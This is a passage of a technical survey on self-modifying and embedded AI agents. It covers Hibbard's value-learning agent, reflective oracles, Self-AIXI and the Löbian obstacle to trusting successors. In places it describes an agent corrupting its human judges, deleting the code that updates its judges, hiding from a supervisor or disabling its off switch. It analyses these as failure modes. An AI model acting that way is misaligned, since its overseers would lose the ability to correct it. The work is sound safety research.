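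The 2015 paper uses an earlier point in time for a different purpose, to choose who judges the results of the agent's actions. It defines the utility of a history as the value that people, as simulated by the agent's model, would assign to it. An agent could score well by making people easier to please, which Hibbard calls corrupting the reward generator. He sees a dilemma in choosing the judges. If the people who exist just before each action judge its results, the agent follows human values as they develop, but it also has an incentive to influence those people. Using people from a single date to judge every action removes this incentive. But the agent's program must then move the date forward from time to time, while the agent predicts as if the date were fixed, so it may have a reason to delete the part of its program that moves the date.

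Hibbard chooses judges from just before each action and adds a test. Let δ(n) be the value of the action's results as judged by people at a later step n, minus the value of the same results as judged by people just before the action. The action keeps its observed value if it passes the test and gets 0 if it fails. He offers three versions of the test for an action at step i:

- δ(n) ≤ 0 at every step n from i until now.
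- The sum of all the δ(n) is at most 0.
- The sum of (n − i + 1)·δ(n) is at most 0, which gives later changes more weight.

Suppose the differences at three successive steps are −0.3, 0 and 0.2. The action fails the every-step test because the last difference is positive. It passes the plain-sum test, since the sum is −0.1, but fails the weighted-sum test, since the weighted sum is −0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.3.

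The test compares what people value before and after an action, whatever the reason for any change. If the controller's owner takes up botany for reasons of her own and comes to care more about the plants, the values of the controller's recent actions may all drop to 0. Teaching people to read could also fail the test if it led them to value the resulting library more. The every-step version is especially strict because a single rise at any later time makes an action lose its value. Even in clear cases of manipulation, the test sets only the values of past actions to 0. Hibbard concedes that this prevents similar actions in the future only if the model generalises well, and he finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will. He suggests estimating the probability instead.

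In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard also lets the agent choose its action at random, which helps against an opponent that can predict its choices. In matching pennies, for example, a predictable player loses every round to such an opponent, while one who tosses the coin wins half of them. The environment receives the agent's action but no information about whether it was chosen at random, so the agent now needs one model for its observations and another for its values. Hibbard admits that his full eight-part proposal is complex and probably contains errors.

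### Learning from past upgrades

How well the self-modeling agent judges an upgrade depends on how much it can infer from past upgrades. Hibbard illustrates this with chess, citing D. R. Ferreira, who found in 2013 an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. This relation can be used to predict an improved program's strength before anyone builds it. Hibbard expects his agent to learn in the same way how its utility grows with its resources.

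Chess suits this method unusually well because search depth is a single number, the program is otherwise the same at every depth, and a tester can have it play as many games as needed. But even a relation that fits the data well can fail outside their range. Suppose the greenhouse controller kept the temperature in range for 80 minutes out of 100 at its original speed, 85 after its speed doubled and 90 after it doubled again. A straight line through these figures predicts 100 minutes after two more doublings and an impossible 105 after three.

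The replacement program in the controller's storage is even harder to assess, because it uses a method the controller does not know. Years of experience with faster processors do little to show whether this program has a bug or a different goal. Hibbard answers that the rule for choosing models favours short programs, which tend to explain the agent's own improvements and those of other agents in the same way. If the controller has seen the same software work in ten neighbouring greenhouses, it has evidence about the software without having installed it. This answer is reasonable where such neighbours exist, but it does not help with an upgrade that is the first of its kind.

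In the book, Hibbard suggests that designers can also steer the search for a model by supplying the programming language with ready-made functions whose length does not count against a model that uses them. These functions could cover known physics or economics, or check whether new hardware computes correctly. If past actions that relied on faulty hardware had low values, the best model may explain those values by calling the checking function, and the agent can then apply the same check to hardware it has never used. Because such a model generalises from a reason for failure, it should apply to more cases than a list of machines that failed. But the designers have to think of the check beforehand.

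If the agent has never tried an upgrade or seen anyone else try one, the record contains no observed value for it. The model still returns a number, but that number depends on which program happens to be shortest. Hibbard deals with this by dividing the agent's life into three stages. In the first, the agent only watches while simpler and safer agents act on its behalf. In the second, its designers force it to undergo upgrades and damage and to protect itself, so that it learns how these affect its values. In the third, it is free to choose its own actions.

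From forced trials, the agent can learn about upgrades that someone can reverse and damage that it can survive, but not about what happens when an anvil lands on its memory. The trials also bias the values the agent observes, and Kim and Lee describe a similar problem with AIQI. AIQI's guarantee holds when AIQI itself produced the history it learns from. If a different policy produced the history, AIQI comes to prefer the actions that would be best if that policy made all the later choices. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then stay well short of the best possible value, even in cases where AIXI would not. Similarly, the values observed in Hibbard's second stage reflect how well an upgrade turned out when the designers chose some of the later actions, and the agent may choose differently once it is free.

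AIQI fills gaps in its record by acting at random with a small probability τ at each step. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, τ can be at most 0.001. If the greenhouse controller used τ = 0.001 and had ten possible commands each minute, one of which installs the new program, it would install the program by chance about once a week. Random trials are a poor way to learn about a change that the controller may be unable to undo. The guarantee still holds after such a mistake, because it compares the agent's value with the best that is still possible from the history it has reached.

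### What the agent loses by not looking ahead

An agent that searches the tree of futures can find a plan that nobody has tried. A controller that knows what the valve and the window do can work out that opening the window first and the valve an hour later would suit tomorrow's weather. An agent that only predicts the value of its next action has to infer this from values it has already seen.

Observed values also reflect the agent's old mistakes. Suppose an action leads to a choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and the agent used to choose at random. The action's recorded value is then about 0.5, so the agent will prefer another action with a steady value of 0.6. The agent may now be able to tell which option is better, which would make the first action worth 1. But because it no longer takes that action, it gets no new values to correct the estimate. The same thing can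 happen with an upgrade that the agent once used badly.

Hibbard partly restores looking ahead by including elements of the old equations among the ready-made functions. The model may use them where they help to explain the observed values, but it does not have to, because he wants the search to be free to find shortcuts the designers did not foresee. The agent therefore learns how far ahead to plan.

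### Do agents need special machinery for this?

*World-models containing self-models*, a forum post on the theory of AI, argues that computable agents can simply learn about themselves along with the rest of the world. It also describes one way this can fail. An agent learns which state follows from each state and action, and plans by tree search. One of its actions brings a fairly large reward but forces it to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The agent learns which state follows this action and, after enough episodes, a great deal about the effects of doing nothing. It never learns that the action forces it to do nothing, because its model takes actions as given and its tree search treats every future action as a free choice.

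Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, each ordinary step earns 1 point, and the tempting action earns 5. The tree assigns the tempting action a value of 5 + 9 = 14 points, compared with 10 for ordinary behaviour. But the action earns only 5 points and the agent gets nothing afterwards, and it makes the same mistake in every episode.

The post's remedy is to add a second model, which predicts the next state from the present state alone. Because the agent's own choices help determine the next state, this model implicitly covers how the agent behaves, including when it is unable to act. The agent uses the first model to predict the immediate effect of an action and the second to predict everything after that. It now gives the tempting action its true value of 5. Hibbard's agent also combines one free choice with a learned prediction of what follows, but it predicts a single total instead of a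 series of states.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this failure in general. In their model, a supervisor, a safety rule, a broken motor or something else may change the agent's chosen action before it takes effect. They prove that an agent whose values come from an equation with a "max" over its next actions, as in Q-learning, ends up with the policy that would be best if nothing ever interfered, so it does not learn to avoid damaging itself. Methods that judge a whole policy by the reward it actually collects do take interference into account, as do methods that compute values from the actions that actually took place. With the latter, however, an agent that always picks the action with the highest value may have no stable policy to settle on.

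Langlois and Everitt see an advantage in ignoring interference, because an agent that does so has no reason to hide from its supervisor or disable its off switch. An agent that learns that losing control is bad for it may do both. Hibbard's agent can learn this, since its observed values come from what really happened. Just as it can learn that anvils are bad for it, it can learn that being switched off is bad for it, unless its utility function gives a good score to histories in which people correct it.

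A commenter on *World-models containing self-models* objects that the second model leaves out how the agent works. Suppose the controller's new program has a counter that overflows after 65,536 readings, or about 45 days. The first month's record looks perfect, and a model built from it predicts that the program will keep working. An agent that could reason about the program's text might find the fault on the first day.

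The commenter also asks how much computation a hypothesis would need to include such reasoning. If an agent considers every hypothesis up to l bits long and runs each for up to t steps, it needs about 2^l · t steps. A hypothesis that describes the agent has only t steps to predict this whole computation. For l = 20, it has to predict a computation about a million times longer than its own. The post's author agrees that this is a problem and suggests that approximation could solve it, since an agent modelling itself only has to predict something as clever as it is. Approximation is clearly enough for some purposes. For example, Ferreira's relation predicts how well a chess program will play at a greater depth without predicting any of its moves. The commenter replies that no general theory yet explains how a small computation can predict features of a much larger one.

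## Universal predictors that count themselves among their hypotheses

Hibbard's agent learns an approximate model of its own values, but nobody has proved that the model becomes accurate with experience. Such proofs exist for Bayesian learning, provided that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. An agent inside its world has trouble meeting this condition because the true hypothesis must describe the agent too.

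### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a starting weight and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. If the true hypothesis starts with weight 1/1,000, the agent gives every sequence of observations at least a thousandth of its true probability. Scored by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the agent's forecasts can do at most about 10 bits worse than the true hypothesis's over the agent's whole life, so its errors must shrink toward zero. This limit does not hold if the true hypothesis has weight 0.

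The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer studied this condition in 1993 for players who learn about each other over a long series of games. Each player must give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies that the others actually use. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting problem as finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players whose beliefs range over that class.

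Small classes with this property are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. Every strategy in their class cooperates until a fixed step or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best response is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside it. Including all possible strategies doesn't solve the problem, because there are uncountably many and they can't all have positive weight.

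AIXI has the same problem with its environment, because all its hypotheses are computable and a world that contains AIXI is not.

### Predicting actions and observations together

One simple repair is to let each hypothesis generate the whole history, including the actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail in a very easy environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the rewards falls towards zero, while under AIXI's model it stays above a fixed positive number.

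The model's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, because some programs never print another symbol. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the agent divides each probability by their sum, it learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. Their negative result relies on a worst-case sequence of actions, which is uncomputable and which joint AIXI may never produce. They had to allow for it because the agent's actions come from a process that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

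### An oracle for programs that consult it

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it could not compute. An oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that can answer questions about programs with access to the same oracle. These programs may toss coins, and each question is whether the probability that a given program M outputs 1 is greater than a threshold p.

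- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If it is below p, the oracle answers "no".
- If it equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule deals with a program M that defeats every ordinary forecasting routine by doing the opposite of whatever is predicted. M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time and q would be 0. The only consistent value is therefore q = 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rule allows the oracle to answer at random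 in that case.

The odds need not be even. If M asks about a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives q = 0.7.

Another program can still find out how M behaves. For the first version of M, the oracle always answers "yes" to thresholds below 1/2 and "no" to thresholds above it. A program that halves the range with each question can locate M's probability to within about a thousandth in ten questions. But nobody can predict M's next output with certainty.

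### Why a consistent oracle exists

An oracle is consistent only if its answer probabilities remain correct when programs use the answers. Fallenstein and colleagues relate this requirement to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has such an equilibrium if the players may choose at random.

A finite set of questions can be turned into a game if the programs ask only questions from the set and only a limited number of times. Each question (M, p) has a player who chooses 0 or 1. The payoff for 0 is p, and the payoff for 1 is the probability that M outputs 1. The player therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above p, chooses 0 if it is below p, and randomizes only if the two are equal. The oracle follows the same rules, so the players' equilibrium probabilities can serve as its answers.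 Additional players supply independent copies of an answer for programs that ask the same question more than once.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a consistent oracle exists for the infinite set of all questions, but gave no way of finding one. Leike and colleagues later found a procedure. At stage k, it lists tables that answer the first k questions with probabilities in multiples of 2^(−k), runs the programs for k steps, and rejects any table that contradicts the results. It then extends a surviving table to the next stage, and backtracks if no extension survives. The answers settle in the limit, but as with the limit-computable version of AIXI, nobody can tell when they have settled.

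A reflective oracle therefore cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use that ability to compute, without randomness, how the oracle would answer a question about the program itself, and then do the opposite. The oracle's random answers hide just enough information to prevent this.

### Agents that can predict their equals

An agent with two actions needs to ask only one question. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that evaluates both actions. If action 1 has an expected utility of 0.8 and action 0 has 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6. The agent asks whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". If the actions tie, the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer is correct, so ties don't cause the trouble they cause for AIXI.

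E can include other agents of the same kind in its evaluation without an endless loop, because each agent queries the oracle once and stops. In matching pennies, two such agents each show heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle.

Leike and colleagues consider the class of all policies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable policy and the best policies for Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over the class. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that such a Bayesian agent has a grain of truth even if its world contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. Researchers at MIRI had already used reflective oracles to define reflective AIXI, an agent that is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers.

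Earlier theorems seemed to rule out any large class with this property. A well-known theorem by John Nachbar assumes that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, and that the random strategy makes each of the counterpart's moves with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the oracle class breaks this assumption. It includes a random strategy that, at step t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program on a list of all programs. Each deterministic program therefore eventually makes a move that this strategy would never make.

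A grain of truth makes an agent's predictions reliable, but its actions may still be poor. If one wrong move could cause a permanent loss, a Bayesian agent may never try an action that is in fact safe. Leike and colleagues address this with Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents in an unknown computable game do this, each one's policy becomes nearly the best response to the others. Wyeth and colleagues add that in a repeated game with known rules, ordinary Bayesian players also end up close to an equilibrium, without deliberate exploration.

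These results assume that all the agents consult the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this. The assumption is more natural for an agent that predicts itself, because a single agent can use one oracle for all its beliefs.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI searches a tree of futures before each action and has to search again after each observation. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this search with learning. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture of environments, ξ, as AIXI does. It also has a mixture of policies, ζ, which it uses to predict its own actions. After each action, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy assigned to the action, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. If two policies start with equal weight and assigned the action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their weights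 become 3/4 and 1/4.

Self-AIXI then takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = the expected discounted reward of taking a after history h and then acting as ζ predicts, in the environment that ξ predicts

The agent optimises only its present action and predicts its later ones. Its choice is at least as good as the average of the actions ζ predicted it would take. Since this choice becomes part of the history, ζ learns to predict it, and the next choice can improve on this better behaviour.

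The main theorem of Catt and colleagues is that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's, both judged by ξ, tends to zero along the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The proof assumes that the true environment is in the mixture ξ and that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the mixture ζ. Satisfying the second assumption is another grain-of-truth problem. Adding the policy to ζ does not solve it, because this changes ζ's predictions and may therefore change the policy. Catt and colleagues left open which policy classes satisfy the assumption, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle does.

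The proof also needs a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". Let Δ(h) be the best possible value after h minus the value of the agent's policy. The condition requires that, for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ, no action leads to an expected Δ more than 1 + α times the expected Δ after the agent's own action. This allows an increase of at most about 11% for γ = 0.9 and about 1% for γ = 0.99, so the condition is stricter for agents that care more about the future.

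Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 earns half a point at every ordinary step. It can instead push a door, which opens after three pushes in a row. The pushes earn nothing, but once the door is open, every step earns a full point. Ordinary behaviour is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 points, and opening the door is worth 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29. AIXI opens the door if it knows about it. But if Self-AIXI is nearly certain that it will go on behaving as usual, it values one push at about 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because it doesn't expect to push again. This is less than 5, so it takes the ordinary step, which confirms its prediction.

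This example violates the condition. On the agent's usual course, Δ is 7.29 − 5 = 2.29. After one push, it is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1, an increase of about 35%.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has proved it for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. They show that, for any fixed number k, an agent that plans k steps ahead and then relies on its self-model can fail to approach the behaviour of an unlimited planner. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1. The environment in their proof is computable, but they chose it and the starting weights to produce the failure, so the proof does not show how common such failures are.

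Kim and Lee suggest making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability. They prove, without the disputed assumptions, that this version eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible value. The agent in the example needs two random pushes in a row before it can see that a third is worthwhile. If one step in a thousand is random and half of the random actions are pushes, two random pushes in a row occur about once in four million steps.

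### An agent that its environment computes

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but nothing in its environment can rewrite its program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this protection in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. The program outputs a proposed next version of itself, but the environment determines the actual one. An outside machine of unlimited speed still runs the code. In the second stage, the environment runs the code too, so the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides.

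Let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. Orseau and Ring define the value of a sequence of such contents as

V(π₁…π_t) = sum over π_(t+1) of ρ(π_(t+1) | π₁…π_t) · [γ_(t+1) · u(π₁…π_(t+1)) + V(π₁…π_(t+1))]

Here ρ is a model of the environment, u is the utility function, and γ_(t+1) is the weight of utility at step t + 1. The best agent is the starting program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁).

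Hibbard's equations for an ordinary agent take a "max" at every step. This equation instead averages over what the environment may do to the program. The one maximisation is over starting programs, and whoever writes the program performs it. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are also part of the environment. The limit l is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. It applies only to the starting program, which can grow later.

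In an example set in the Game of Life, the agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere in the grid can destroy the heart, so a good starting program has to avoid them. The program does not need to contain a description of the utility function. It may also drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings until there is no clear boundary between agent and environment.

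This definition covers anvils, upgrades and limited computing time without special rules. It also avoids the self-reference problem, because it scores each program by its results and doesn't specify how far the best program models itself. In principle, the designer of the greenhouse controller could use it to choose between a program that installs the replacement and one that doesn't, but it gives the controller no method for making that choice.

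Wyeth and Hutter doubt that such a general definition is a useful theory of intelligence. It assumes very little about the world, and Orseau and Ring themselves prove that if the environment can read the agent's code, no agent does at least as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

### The cost for a finite agent

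The general procedure for finding a reflective oracle is far too slow to use. At stage k, the answer probability for each of k questions can take 2^k + 1 values, so there are (2^k + 1)^k possible tables. For ten questions, this is about 10^30 tables. The procedure may not need to check them all, but the table it finds may still change at a later stage.

A finite set of questions is easier to handle because any method for finding a Nash equilibrium will answer them. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players for n questions whose programs query the oracle at most B times each. The game has six players for two controllers that each query the oracle once about the other, and 70 players for ten questions with up to three queries each. A small agent could therefore reason consistently about a few programs if it knows the questions in advance.

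Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because its limit-computable oracle allows an approximation that can be stopped at any time. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement. A faster processor would not help an agent that already has the answer to every calculation it needs.

Orseau and Ring's definition puts the computational burden on the designer. There are 2^l starting programs of exactly l bits, or about 10^30 for l = 100, and valuing even one requires a model of the world that includes the computer running that program. A designer can still use the idea on a small scale by simulating a few candidate programs in a rough model of the greenhouse.

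Self-AIXI is the easiest of these agents to approximate. Catt and colleagues built a version that uses context tree weighting, which averages the predictions of many simple models without running each one separately. It did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three of five environments and equally well in the other two. The convergence theorem covers such a version only if its simple models include its own policy. Catt and colleagues expect good performance if some policy in the mixture is close to the best one, but they leave the detailed analysis to later work.

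The greenhouse controller has enough computing resources for a crude self-model of this kind, such as a table of how often it opens the valve at each temperature. With this table and a rough model of the greenhouse, it could estimate the value of its next setting. The table would not help much in deciding whether to install the replacement, because it records only the old program's choices.

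## Why a proof-based agent cannot simply trust an equal successor

The greenhouse controller's record of its old choices is poor evidence about a new program. But the controller also has the new program's text, so it could look for a proof that the program keeps the temperature in range. A proof can cover everything a program will do without listing each action. MIRI's *New report* on self-improving agents argues that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent that wants help from something smarter than itself therefore needs a reason to trust it, such as a proof, that does not depend on predicting particular actions. This requirement is called the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

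The principle is unnecessary when the successor is simple. If the replacement were a table with one valve setting for each temperature, the controller could check every entry. The principle is meant for successors more like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. *Vingean reflection*, an article on a forum for AI safety research, explains that Deep Blue's programmers relied on a more abstract belief than a forecast of its moves. They knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to think it was playing to win. In logic, the principle allows the parent to reason about "every action the successor takes" or "some action the successor takes", but not about one particular action.

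### The parent's argument, line by line

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, study agents that each have a goal G and a formal theory T. Such an agent performs an action b only after it finds a proof in T of "if I perform b, then G". A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them in its later versions. At a minimum, a parent that follows this proof rule should be able to approve a successor that follows it too.

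Suppose the parent and the successor have the same goal and the same theory. The parent may start the successor only if it can prove in T that doing so achieves G. It might argue as follows:

1. If I start the successor, it will perform some action b.
2. The successor performs an action b only if T proves "if the successor performs b, then G".
3. So if I start the successor, it will perform some b for which T proves "if the successor performs b, then G".
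4. Whatever T proves is true, so if the successor performs this b, then G.
5. So if I start the successor, then G.

The parent can establish lines 1 and 2 by reading the successor's program. Line 1 holds, for example, if the successor already has a slow method that is sure to work and spends its time looking for a better one. The argument also satisfies the Vingean principle, because b stands for whatever the successor does.

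The problem is line 4, which the parent can write down only if T proves that T is sound, at least for sentences of this form. If the parent had the successor's proof, it could check that proof and would not need line 4. But the successor has not found the proof yet, and to find it first, the parent would have to do the successor's reasoning itself.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be any theory that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list, and let φ be any sentence in its language. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

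Write Prov(φ) for "T proves φ", and A → B for "if A, then B". The proof of the theorem uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ), because checking a proof is a finite computation and T can reproduce it.
- (b) T proves that if Prov(φ → ψ) and Prov(φ), then Prov(ψ).
- (c) T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)), which is fact (a) carried out inside T.

It also uses a sentence L that is equivalent, provably in T, to "Prov(L) → φ". Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can print its own text: L contains a quoted template from which one can rebuild the whole of L. T then proves each of these lines:

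1. Prov(φ) → φ, by assumption.
2. L → (Prov(L) → φ), from the definition of L.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ), from line 2 by (a) and (b).
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)), from line 3 by (b).
5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), by (c).
6. Prov(L) → Prov(φ), from lines 4 and 5.
7. Prov(L) → φ, from lines 6 and 1.
8. L, because line 7 is what L is equivalent to.
9. Prov(L), from line 8 by (a).
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

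The proof works for any sentence φ. If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption in line 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", meaning that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In the parent's case, φ is the sentence "if the successor performs b, then G". If T could prove, for every b, that this sentence is true whenever T proves it, then by Löb's theorem T would already prove the sentence for every b, even when b is opening all the windows in a frost. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proof of a sentence only where T already proves that sentence, so the trust adds nothing. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

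*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a critical forum post, questions the assumption that the successor might present a proof of any formula. A parent could restrict the formulas on which its successor may act, but Löb's theorem would still apply, because it holds for each sentence separately. If T does not prove φ, then T cannot prove "if T proves φ, then φ", even when φ is the only formula on which the successor may act.

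The obstacle also arises for agents that compare expected utilities, not only for those with goals they either achieve or miss. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe such an agent. It has a default action and a "suggester", a clever component that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A simple checker examines the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the default. The model also includes a probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down at the next step, for example because an anvil falls on the agent.

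Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. The agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor with the same design, because the argument relies on T being sound. If T did prove the successor's proofs reliable, T would also prove, by Löb's theorem, that no possible action is worse than the successor's default. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, faces the same obstacle.

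### A chain that runs out

A parent can prove its successor's theory sound if its own theory is stronger. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest arrangement, which comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same for T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because line 4 of its argument is now an axiom. That successor can approve a program that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the chain reaches T₀, and the last program cannot approve a successor that uses any of these theories.

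The parent also cannot avoid the descent by picking a successor that it knows to be equally strong. Suppose T proves that everything another theory T′ proves is true, and also proves that T′ contains all of T's axioms. Then T proves that everything T proves is true, so by Löb's theorem T proves every statement.

Starting with a finite index higher than seven only delays the end of the countdown. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged is also a choice of successor, so a controller that started with T₇ and justified its own continuation every minute would run out of indices in seven minutes. Starting with an infinite index does not help either. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with infinite "ordinals", the smallest of which is ω, and one can define a theory T_ω that includes every Tₙ. But a parent that uses T_ω has to give its successor a finite index, perhaps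 a million, and the countdown then continues as before. Larger ordinals also fail, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

The successor also loses some ability to reason at each step down. Goodstein sequences give an example. The sequence for 4 starts with 4 written as 2². Replacing each 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and replacing each base 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The numbers in a Goodstein sequence can grow enormously, but every such sequence eventually falls to 0. PA can prove this for each particular starting number, but it cannot prove the general statement that it holds for all of them. PA does prove that it has a proof for each starting number, so adding the axioms that whatever PA proves is true makes the general statement provable. A successor that reasons in PA alone could therefore never justify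 an action that depends on the general statement, although its parent, which has the added axioms, could.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not expect the difficulty to block AI. They treat it as a gap in the theory of how an agent can reason about itself, and agents need not wait for proofs before acting. MIRI also thinks real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but regards proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Fallenstein and Soares add that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code. The greenhouse controller will never prove that its glass won't break, but it might well prove that a new program never opens the valve above 30 degrees. Ideally, it would also prove this about every program that might follow. Other researchers dispute the obstacle's premises.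 Hibbard argues that finite agents in a finite universe do not need the theories to which Löb's theorem applies, and some replace proof with probabilistic trust.

### The agent that never presses the button

The parent cannot solve the problem by assuming line 4 as an axiom. A theory can contain an axiom asserting its own soundness, since sentences can refer to themselves, but by Löb's theorem any such theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate the problem with the "procrastination paradox", which Yudkowsky described in 2013 and which requires hardly any logic.

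An agent wants someone to press a button at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting changes nothing. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so waiting is fine. After waiting, it is in the same situation and reasons the same way again, so the button never gets pressed.

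In the formal version, pressing is the default action and has a utility of 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. With the extra axiom, the agent can prove that its next choice will be at least as good as the default, so waiting is also worth at least 1, and the checker accepts it. An agent using plain ZFC cannot prove this, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox. The lack of self-trust that blocks harmless rewrites also prevents endless delay, so a good repair has to permit the rewrites while still preventing the delay.

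Discounting is one remedy for the example. If a press one step later is worth only 0.99, waiting can be worth at most 0.99, and sound reasoning favours pressing now. But discounting doesn't make the axiom consistent, and the informal argument requires only that an agent trust its later selves enough. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs to get around Löb's theorem, runs into almost the same paradox.

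### Chains that do not run out

An endless chain of successors needs a sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound. Giving each theory Tₙ the axioms that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true makes the theories inconsistent, because they all have the same form. T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index in one of its own proofs gives a proof in T₁. So T₀ can prove that if it proves a sentence that mentions no index, T₁ proves it too, and T₀'s axioms then imply that the sentence is true. T₀ has therefore proved itself sound for such sentences, so by Löb's theorem it proves all of them.

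Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first construction adds a condition to the axioms. Each theory Tₙ includes PA, along with axioms stating that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and it is much stronger than PA. A computation can check the condition for any single n, so each theory can prove that its own condition holds and then rely on the next theory. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent, so the step of adding 1 to every index no longer works in general. Each agent can approve the next, and all of their theories are at least as strong as PA.

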